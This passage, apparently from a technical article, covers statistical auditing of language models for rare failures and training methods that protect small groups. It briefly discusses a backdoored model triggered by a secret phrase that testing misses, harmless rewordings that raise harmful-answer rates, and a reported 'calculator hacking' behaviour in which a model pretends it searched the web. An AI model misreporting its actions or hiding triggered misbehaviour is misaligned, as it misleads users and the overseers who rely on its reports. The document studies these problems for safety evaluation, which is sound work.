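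If the prediction model selects the wrong prompts, the estimate is too low on average, because no group of that size can have a larger average effect than the worst-affected one. Kallus proves a general version of this result. An estimate that clearly indicates harm is therefore good evidence even when the prediction model is poor, but an estimate of little or no harm may only mean that the model missed the worst-affected prompts.

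#### Noise looks like variation

The auditor could skip the prediction model, estimate each prompt's effect from repeated runs and average the largest estimates. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015) calls this a nested risk estimator. The estimator overstates the effect on the worst-affected prompts, because unlucky runs make some prompts' effects look larger than they are.

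The bias can be severe when violations are rare. In the random sample of 10,000 pairs, the worst 0.2% is 20 prompts, and about 19 of them would show a violation only with the claim, so the estimate of $W(0.2\%)$ would be about 95 points instead of 40. For the worst 1%, where the true value is 8, the estimate would be about 19 points with one run of each version, 16 with ten and 9 with a hundred. According to *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026), the bias of such estimates shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of runs per input when that number is large.

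Kallus's inequality explains the direction of the bias. Averaging individual effects within groups lowers the tail, and adding random noise to each prompt's effect raises it. Ignoring the sign of the effects causes a similar problem. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected average size of the estimated changes is at least the true average size, and can exceed it by up to $1/\sqrt{2m}$ when each version is run $m$ times. That is 22 percentage points for ten runs and 7 for a hundred.

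As in slice discovery, the auditor can address this problem by choosing the worst prompts with one set of runs and measuring them with another. With ten runs of each version, the worst 1% would include nearly all of the low-resource medical prompts, and fresh runs on that group would give an estimate close to the true 8 points. With only one run of each version, the worst 1% would include fewer than half of them, and the fresh estimate would be about 3 points. The auditor can report the estimates from both the original and the fresh runs, because the first tends to be too high and the second too low.

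#### Smaller shares need more data

Only about $\alpha n$ of $n$ random prompts fall in the tail, so the error of the estimate is of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. Measuring the worst 0.2% as precisely as the worst 10% can take 50 times as many prompts. Cai and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this increase in the worst case.

They also give a margin of error that holds for any distribution of the changes. For the worst 1% of 10,000 prompts, at 95% confidence, this margin is 89 points, even if the auditor knows every prompt's change exactly. Guaranteeing a margin of 5 points would take about 650,000 prompts. The typical error can be far smaller. In the invented audit, it would be about 1.8 points for the worst 1% if the per-prompt effects were known, because a sample of 10,000 contains 20 low-resource medical prompts, give or take four or five.

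Oversampling helps if the auditor has some idea which inputs are in the tail. For agents that work in many steps, *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) proposes concentrating tests on the steps whose uncertainty most affects the tail average. When the tail is so small that the sample may contain none of its prompts, the auditor has to extrapolate.

### When the worst group isn't a slice

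The worst-affected 1% may be a collection of unrelated prompts that don't form a meaningful slice, and it may never resemble any real population. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example with a medical model whose inputs depend on which patients doctors choose to test. For shares below 27%, the worst-case change in testing was one where doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Jeong and Namkoong also say that their measure may be too conservative when only some kinds of change are plausible.

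This objection matters more when the worst-share effect is large. If the effect is small, every group of inputs of that size has a small average effect, including the realistic groups. With a large effect, the auditor has to find out whether the inputs that produce it have anything in common.

Kallus suggests two ways to describe the members of the worst-affected group. One is to predict effects with a linear model or a decision tree, which people can read to see who is in the group. The other is to check what fraction of the group comes from groups of particular concern. In the invented audit, low-resource medical prompts would make up 20% of the worst 1%, compared with 0.2% of all inputs. The auditor could then write a rule that identifies such prompts and test it on fresh prompts, as with any discovered slice.

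Sometimes the description also explains the harm. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, had a language model write rules for deciding which requests a batch of computing work should accept, and compared them with first-come, first-served on the same streams of requests. Rules designed for the best average result were about 30% better on average, but did worse on 7.5% of streams. On the worst 5% of streams, they were 9.2% worse on average. Most of the failures were on short streams, because the rules turned down low-value requests to wait for better ones that never came. (Developers can also optimize for the tail directly, which Karimi and colleagues go on to do.)

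A group of inputs may be real even if nobody can describe it, as with the X-rays on which better models did worse. The lack of a description is therefore a reason to collect more data rather than dismiss the result.

The other way is to restrict which groups count by choosing the characteristics in $X$. This makes the worst group easier to interpret but can hide the effect. In the invented audit, $W(0.2\%)$ is 4 points if $X$ contains only the topic, 8 if it contains only the language and 40 if it contains both.

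The auditor can also limit how the mix of inputs may change. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) lets the auditor keep the distribution of some characteristics fixed while others vary, and suggests that the worst group could inform a warning label for the model's users. Li and colleagues argue that its estimator isn't properly debiased, but the restriction doesn't depend on that estimator. Suppose medical questions stay at 1% of all inputs after a launch in a new country, but the language people ask them in can change. At worst, every medical question is in the low-resource language, and the average effect is 1% × 40 = 0.4 points. The unrestricted $W(1\%)$ is 8 points, because it also allows medical questions to become 20 times as common.

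## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

The worst-share effect is an average over the prompts the auditor sampled. A failure that happens once in a million answers will probably be missing from the sample, but it can still matter after release. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

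### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the auditor runs $n$ independent trials and sees no violations. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 trials produce no failures, we can rule out failure rates above about 1%, by the same arithmetic as the percentile rule for circuits. If 300 paired prompts produce no failures in either version, the claim's effect on the failure rate could still be anywhere between about −1.2 and +1.2 percentage points.

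An auditor who tests $K$ slices usually wants all the bounds to hold at once. The simplest way is to allow each one only a $5\%/K$ chance of being wrong, which gives

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{\ln(K/0.05)}{n}.$$

With 50 slices and 300 clean trials in each, the bound rises from 1% to 2.3%. Lowering it to 1% again requires about 690 clean trials per slice. The bound grows slowly with the number of slices, and with 500 slices of 300 clean trials each it would be only 3.1%.

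To estimate the violation rate in a slice, the trials have to come from that slice. If 3,000 random prompts produce no violations, the overall rate is probably below 0.1%. But only about six of those are medical prompts in the low-resource language, and six trials without a violation can't rule out a rate of 39% there.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used a similar bound for kinds of failure instead of slices in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT at a frequency above 0.00286%. They assumed that at most ten new kinds existed, and that their audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled responses. A failure needs an expected count of 20 to occur at least ten times with 99.5% probability, so they set the threshold at 20/700,000.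 The audit found no new kind of misalignment.

This result depends on the audit's sensitivity as well as the sample size. If the audit could reliably detect a single occurrence, the threshold would be about a quarter as high. If it could miss a failure that occurred ten times, the bound wouldn't hold.

### Rare prompts and rare responses

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can mean that one prompt in 10,000 always fails, or that every prompt fails once in 10,000 answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to sort estimation methods into those that estimate how often a dangerous prompt turns up and those that estimate how often a fixed prompt gets a dangerous response.

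If failures come from rare prompts, the auditor needs more prompts, because rerunning the same safe ones will never reveal the problem. If they come from rare responses, a few prompts are enough, but each needs thousands of runs. Persistent users are also a greater risk when the responses are rare. Someone who sends an ordinary prompt 10,000 times then has a 63% chance of getting at least one failure, compared with almost no chance when the prompts are rare.

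Rare failures can be concentrated in very specific prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on school math problems with varied names and numbers. The researchers took a majority vote over several answers, which removes many random errors and leaves those that a prompt causes consistently. On one problem about colored balls, 82% of a model's errors came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another problem, 86% of a different model's errors came when the recipe used one part water.

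The probability of a failure also depends on which prompts people send. Eshra and colleagues generated prompts from several artificial distributions and measured how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially between distributions, and the researchers advise against treating them as rates in real use.

### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

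The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the probability that one sampled response to it shows the behavior. In the earlier notation, it is $p_0(x)$ without the profession claim and $p_1(x)$ with it. Two prompts can both look safe in a test even though one fails once in a thousand responses and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences to forecast failures among many more prompts than they test.

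They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which is about −2.6 for one in a million, −2.2 for one in 10,000 and 0.4 for one half. They then take the ten highest scores. For each, they calculate $S(\psi)$, the fraction of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line,

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. To forecast the highest score among $N$ prompts, they extend the line to the point where $S = 1/N$ and convert the score back:

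$$\psi_N = -\frac{\ln N + b}{a}, \qquad p_N = e^{-e^{-\psi_N}}.$$

(The paper prints the first of these with the opposite sign for $b$.)

For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the top 0.1% at least $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in prompts has then cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend stays on a straight line, each further tenfold increase cuts it by a third again, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then produce the failure about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

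The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of $S$ is nearly linear in the tail. Jones and colleagues give only a loose argument for expecting this type, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

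To test it, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that the tested model would give one particular harmful answer, directly from its word probabilities. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest of these probabilities among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

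The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal fit, which uses all the scores instead of the ten highest. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets reduced the average error, to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude with 1,000 prompts.

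The method also applies to the chance of at least one failure when each of $N$ prompts gets one response,

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1 - p_i).$$

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 prompts fails once in 100,000 answers on average, answering each prompt once gives a 63% chance of at least one failure.

A model can word the same harmful information in many ways, so the probability of one particular answer understates the risk. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted every answer that contained a key term. The forecasts of the worst prompt were wrong by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. But this method took far more computing, and 100 answers are too few to distinguish a prompt that fails once in 10,000 answers from one that never fails.

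### Importance sampling

Testing a single answer per query can miss many failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the queries, but when the model gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each query, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so testing only the most likely answer would have hidden the difference between the two models.

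With this many answers, the judge's mistakes matter too. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries whose answers are all safe. Few evaluations measure a judge's error rate that precisely, so people should read the flagged answers before treating them as rare failures.

Running every prompt 10,000 times is expensive. *Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing answers from a variant of the model in which failures are more common, then correcting for the difference. With $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the variant, the estimate is

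$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and $p_{\text{target}}$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original model and the variant give to that answer. If the variant is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original model's answers is harmful, and half of the variant's are. In an ideal case, every harmful answer would have the same weight of 1/5,000. About 250 of 500 answers from the variant would be harmful, so the estimate would be (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4.5% of that value. Reaching the same precision with the original model would take about 5 million answers, and 500 of its answers would have only a 5% chance of including even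 one harmful answer.

Real weights vary, so the reduction in sampling is smaller. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their version needs access to the model's parameters, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model.

#### When the variant misses a kind of failure

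The estimate is correct on average as long as the variant can produce every answer that the original can, but it can be badly wrong in almost every run. Suppose the original model has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The variant produces the first kind in half its answers and the second in only one in a million. A run of 500 answers will almost certainly contain no failures of the second kind, and the estimate will be about half the true value. About one run in 2,000 will include a failure of the second kind, and its large weight will raise the estimate to around 10%, a thousand times too high.

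Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage and designed the method in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* to limit it. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could estimate independently. On GPT-2, for events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the reference value. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-million event, but not always from a one-in-100-million event. The models were small, and the events were chosen partly because their probabilities were easy to check.

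A search for rare failures can also find nothing and give an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu studied methods for finding rare prompts that make a small model produce a chosen word. Methods that searched through prompts often returned zero for the rarest words. A method that used the model's activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. It did better than a less biased method when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates, and usually worse when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. An auditor should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate would be than an overestimate before choosing a method.

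Liu and colleagues use only the original model, not a variant. Their method starts many answers and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies some from the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones. Each group's total weight stays the same, so copies of an answer split its weight. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers. It is correct on average however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise.

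The same reweighting works for rare prompts. Kim and colleagues sampled more heavily from the numbers and names that had caused errors, then weighted each result by how common its prompt was in the original distribution. For one combination of model and problem, they needed 156 times fewer runs than with random sampling. For the others, the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and sometimes negligible because the errors were spread widely.

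#### Harmless rewording

An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their queries in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not meant to get around the safeguards, but the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording.

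Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference, but much of it remained in fresh samples. On 100 of the queries, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 5% of the original wordings and 31% of the worst rewordings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 11% and 61%.

An auditor should therefore estimate elicitation probabilities for many wordings of each question and forecast from all of them. Angell and colleagues did this with 30% of their reworded queries and accurately predicted the highest risks among the other 70%. They split the queries at random, so most questions probably had wordings in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than predicting the risk on new topics.

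### Fitting the tail by slice

A forecast from a random sample assumes that the highest-scoring prompts in the test are the start of the same tail that will produce the worst prompts after release. This assumption fails when a small group of inputs has its own tail.

Suppose the auditor in the invented example also worries about a more serious violation that never appeared in the paired runs. The elicitation probabilities with the claim switched on are as follows.

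| Prompts | Top 1 in 10 | Top 1 in 100 | Requests a day | Worst prompt in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All others | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 998,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Medical, low-resource language | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 1 in 15 |

The last column extends each group's line to the number of requests in that group. A random sample of 100 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none from the low-resource medical slice. The ten highest scores would then all come from other prompts, and the forecast worst elicitation probability in a million requests would be 1 in 800,000. The true figure would be about 1 in 15, over 50,000 times higher.

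A larger random sample doesn't solve the problem reliably. Out of 1,000 prompts, about two would come from the slice, and they would probably have the two highest scores. A line fitted to those two points and eight from outside the slice describes neither group. The forecast would also depend heavily on whether the sample contained one, two or three slice prompts.

Other pooled models have the same weakness. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to describe how success rates vary between harmful requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) could not fit its results with a single Beta distribution, because some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while many others rarely did.

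To fit the tails separately, the auditor draws at least 100 prompts from each slice, estimates their elicitation probabilities and fits a line to each slice's ten highest scores. If slice $j$ receives $N_j$ requests, the expected number of requests that score above $\psi$ is

$$\sum_j N_j\, e^{a_j \psi + b_j}.$$

The forecast for the worst request is the score at which this sum equals 1. The formula applies only to scores far enough into each slice's tail that the slice's line fits. The auditor should fit the lines with and without the claim, because the claim might barely change a slice's average while making its worst prompts much more dangerous.

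Each line still depends on only ten points, and forecasts from 100 prompts were the least accurate in the tests by Jones and colleagues. Repeating the fit on random subsets of the prompts shows how much the forecast varies. If a slice has too few prompts for a fit, the auditor can report its zero-failure bound instead.

### From rates to daily failures

Multiplying a slice's daily requests by its failure rate gives the expected number of failures per day. At a million requests a day, the low-resource medical slice in the invented audit receives 2,000, so the earlier totals correspond to 40 violations a day if no users make the claim and 840 if all do. If 2% of users make it, the expected number is about 56 a day.

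A clean test result can be weak evidence that failures are rare. After 300 clean trials in the slice, the failure rate could still be 1%, which by the same multiplication is 20 failures a day. To show with 95% confidence that the slice will average less than one failure over some period, the auditor needs about three clean trials for every request the slice will receive in that period, or 6,000 trials for a day and 2.2 million for a year. Few auditors could run millions of trials, so claims about very rare failures usually have to rely on extrapolation or importance sampling.

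If requests are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability this way for a stated mix of tasks, and notes that independence fails for agents whose tasks are linked through memory or tools. One mistake stored in an agent's memory could cause many later failures, so failures might arrive in clusters even if the expected count is right.

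To predict how often a new model would misbehave after release, Williams and colleagues had it write the next response in users' conversations with an older model and measured how often it misbehaved. Across 60 comparisons, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates after release.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The error came mostly from differences between the simulated setting and the real product, so a larger sample would not have fixed it.

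### Slices missing from the test

All of these methods depend entirely on the prompts they are given. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. If no test prompt contains the phrase, the test prompts' elicitation probabilities contain no information about this behavior, and a line through the ten highest scores can't predict a tail that none of those scores came from. Importance sampling doesn't help either, because it estimates the probability of failure on the prompts the auditor supplies.

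Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and leave changes in that distribution to future work. Such changes don't require a secret phrase. Williams and colleagues warn, for example, that new tools could introduce failures that old conversations don't bring out. Their simulations can also miss very rare failures even if the distribution stays the same. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

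Logs can put an upper limit on how common a missing slice was, but not on how dangerous it is. If 10,000 prompts drawn at random from last month's logs don't contain the phrase, the zero-failure bound puts its share of that month's prompts below 0.03%. At a million requests a day, there could still be up to 300 prompts a day with the phrase, and the model might misbehave on every one. An attacker who learned the phrase could also send it far more often than anyone did last month.

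## Training models to reduce failures in small groups

Once an auditor has found a slice where a feature makes the model unsafe, the developer can try to fix the problem through training. Ordinary training is poorly suited to this because it adjusts the model to reduce its average *loss*, a measure of how bad the output is on each training example, and a small slice has little weight in the average.

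In the invented audit, suppose every training prompt includes the professional claim. Cutting the violation rate on medical prompts in the low-resource language from 42% to 2% would lower the average rate by 0.08 percentage points, while cutting the rate on ordinary prompts from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower it by 0.09 points. If the model could make only one of these changes, minimizing average loss would mean choosing the ordinary prompts. Models also learn from small batches of examples, and most batches would contain none from the slice. If only 2% of users made the claim, 100,000 logged prompts would include about 200 from the slice, and only four of those would include the claim.

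Large models can also memorize the few examples they get of a small group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which water birds usually appear on water and land birds on land. The classifier labeled every training image correctly, including the 56 in the smallest of the four groups. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% overall but only 60.0% in its worst group.

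Researchers developed most of the remedies between 2019 and 2022 on classifiers like this one. The table shows average accuracy followed by accuracy in the worst group, in percent. The balanced sampling figures come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the others from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021). In CelebA, the model has to recognize blond hair, and the data include few blond men. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. In CivilComments, it judges whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of some demographic groups are associated with toxicity.

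| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 96.0 / 75.9 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 82.5 / 64.4 |
| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 82.0 / 68.0 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | not tested | 88.9 / 69.9 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 92.5 / 60.5 |

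Every remedy lowered average accuracy, usually by less than 5 points, and most raised worst-group accuracy by much more.

### Adding and rebalancing data

The obvious first step is to collect more examples from the slice, but they have to include the combination of properties that causes the failure. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that if two properties always occur together in preference data, nobody can separate their effects, and even a strong correlation greatly increases the amount of data needed to do so. If every self-described doctor in the training data writes in English, more data of the same kind won't teach the model how to answer doctors in the low-resource language. The developer has to commission prompts from doctors in that language, or add the claim of being a doctor to existing prompts in it.

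The developer can also rebalance the existing data by discarding examples from large groups until all groups are the same size, or by sampling small groups more often. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared both with more complicated methods on the four datasets above. Discarding examples gave an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO, the best method, and training was seven times faster than with group DRO. Group DRO's overall lead came entirely from MultiNLI, where it was 9 points ahead. Discarding examples did slightly better on average across the other three datasets.

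Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI is different because its misleading words affect only a small part of the data. If so, MultiNLI may be the best guide to a feature that matters in only 0.2% of prompts, and balancing may work less well for such a feature than the averages suggest.

Some of the apparent benefit of the complicated methods probably came from comparing them with weak baselines. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, ordinary training reached 79.7% accuracy in the worst CelebA group, compared with 47.2% in the table. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one that did best on the worst group in a separate validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer who can label only a few examples by group should therefore use them to choose between trained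 models.

Balancing the training data is difficult when one slice is tiny. With 200 low-resource medical prompts out of 100,000, discarding examples until the audit's three slices are equal would leave only 600 prompts. Sampling the slices equally keeps all the data, but each low-resource medical prompt then appears about 500 times as often as an ordinary one, so the model may memorize it.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

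Balancing fixes each group's weight in advance, although some groups are harder to learn than others of the same size. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The model minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest.

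Switching abruptly from one group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_g$ and change it gradually. At each step, the algorithm picks a group, draws an example from it and calculates the loss. It then updates the weight and the model:

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell,$$

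where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. For example, suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2.0 and 0.1. With $\eta_q = 0.1$, after ten updates from each group the harder one has 87% of the weight. If its loss falls, its weight grows more slowly.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it fails if the model memorizes the training data. With standard settings on CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% accuracy in the worst group, because neither had any training errors left to correct. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect.

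Even with that penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. The researchers therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, so that training would give more weight to small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Setting $C$ too high improved accuracy in the small groups but reduced it in the large ones.

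### Training twice

When nobody has labeled the groups, the developer can use the model's mistakes in place of labels. *Just Train Twice* trains an ordinary model briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the same data, with each of those examples repeated many times. On average, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO.

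The method works because the worst group is overrepresented among the mistakes. On Waterbirds, that group made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the mistakes. Replacing each misclassified image with another from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the particular images mattered little. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up only 2.2% of the mistakes, and the method improved worst-group accuracy less.

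In the invented audit, the method would work much better if the developer included the claim in every training prompt, because low-resource medical prompts would then account for 44% of the violations. If only 2% of prompts included the claim, low-resource medical prompts with the claim would account for about 1% of the violations, and the second round of training would mostly repeat examples of other failures.

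The method still needs some group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. A validation set of 119 group-labeled images was enough to prevent this drop, but a set half that size was not.

### Retraining the last layer

A model may already have learned the features it needs for the small group but give them too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a model on bird photos whose backgrounds always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on photos with mixed backgrounds and 94% on a plain grey background, so the model could recognize the birds but was relying on the background.

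The remedy is to retrain only the network's last layer, on a small set of new examples with equal numbers from each group. This takes minutes, but it works less well if the examples come from the original training data. In *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data*, Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov (2024) found that a version of this method also did better than repeating misclassified examples during training on two datasets, one of bank customers and one of census records.

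Retraining only the last layer can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard key properties before the last layer, and that retraining on features from all layers improved worst-group accuracy. For a chatbot, the easiest place to try this is a safety filter, which is a classifier. The chatbot's own last layer helps choose every word it writes, so changing that layer for one group of inputs could affect all the others.

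### Tail averages

The tail average used for the worst-share effect can also serve as a training objective. The developer minimizes the mean loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. Training this way needs no group labels. In theory it protects every group at least that large, but in the table it did little to help the worst group except on CelebA, where the improvement came with a 13-point fall in average accuracy.

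Liu and colleagues traced the problem to changes in which examples made up the tail. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the tail varied between 1% and 10% during training, while its share of the fixed list of mistakes in *Just Train Twice* stayed at 19%. When they updated that list every 10 rounds of training instead of every 50, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.6% to 77.1%. Because a tail average responds to high losses, it can also neglect an effect slice where the loss is still moderate.

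### Multicalibration for overlapping groups

Group DRO assumes that each example belongs to one group, but a prompt can be medical, in a low-resource language and from a self-described doctor all at once. *Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and co-authors introduced in 2018, handles overlapping groups. It applies to models that predict probabilities, such as a filter that estimates the chance $f(X)$ that an answer will break the policy. The filter is multicalibrated if, for every group $S$ on a list and every predicted value $v$,

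$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X \in S,\; f(X) = v\,]\,\big| \leq \epsilon,$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a violation and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. To achieve this, an algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value where the predictions are wrong on average, shifts them by the error, and repeats until it finds none. Each shift reduces the mean squared error, so the search eventually stops.

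Suppose the claim is present and the filter predicts a 9.2% risk for every medical prompt and 0.1% for everything else. Both predictions are right on average. The algorithm then checks all prompts in the low-resource language. Those with a 9.2% prediction are the medical ones, and their true rate is 42%, so the algorithm raises their prediction to 42%. The medical prompts still at 9.2% are now the English ones. Their true rate is 1%, so the algorithm lowers their prediction to 1%. It has identified the dangerous combination even though the list of groups contained only "medical" and "low-resource language".

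The algorithm needs enough examples for every combination of group and predicted value, and a random sample may include too few from a rare group. Even accurate predictions make the chatbot safer only if the developer acts on them, for example by blocking an answer or sending the prompt to a more cautious model.

### Preference training in language models

Developers commonly train chatbots on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. *Direct preference optimization* raises the probability of the preferred answer $y^+$ relative to the rejected one $y^-$ by minimizing

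$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the model in training and the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The standard method averages this loss over all pairs, so the majority's preferences dominate.

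Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, instead minimize the loss of the worst group, using the same kind of weight update as group DRO. They also include each prompt's group in the model's input. Because they draw preference pairs in proportion to group size, they multiply each pair's loss by the total number of pairs divided by the number in its group. The loss on a pair from a group that makes up 0.2% of the data would be multiplied by 500.

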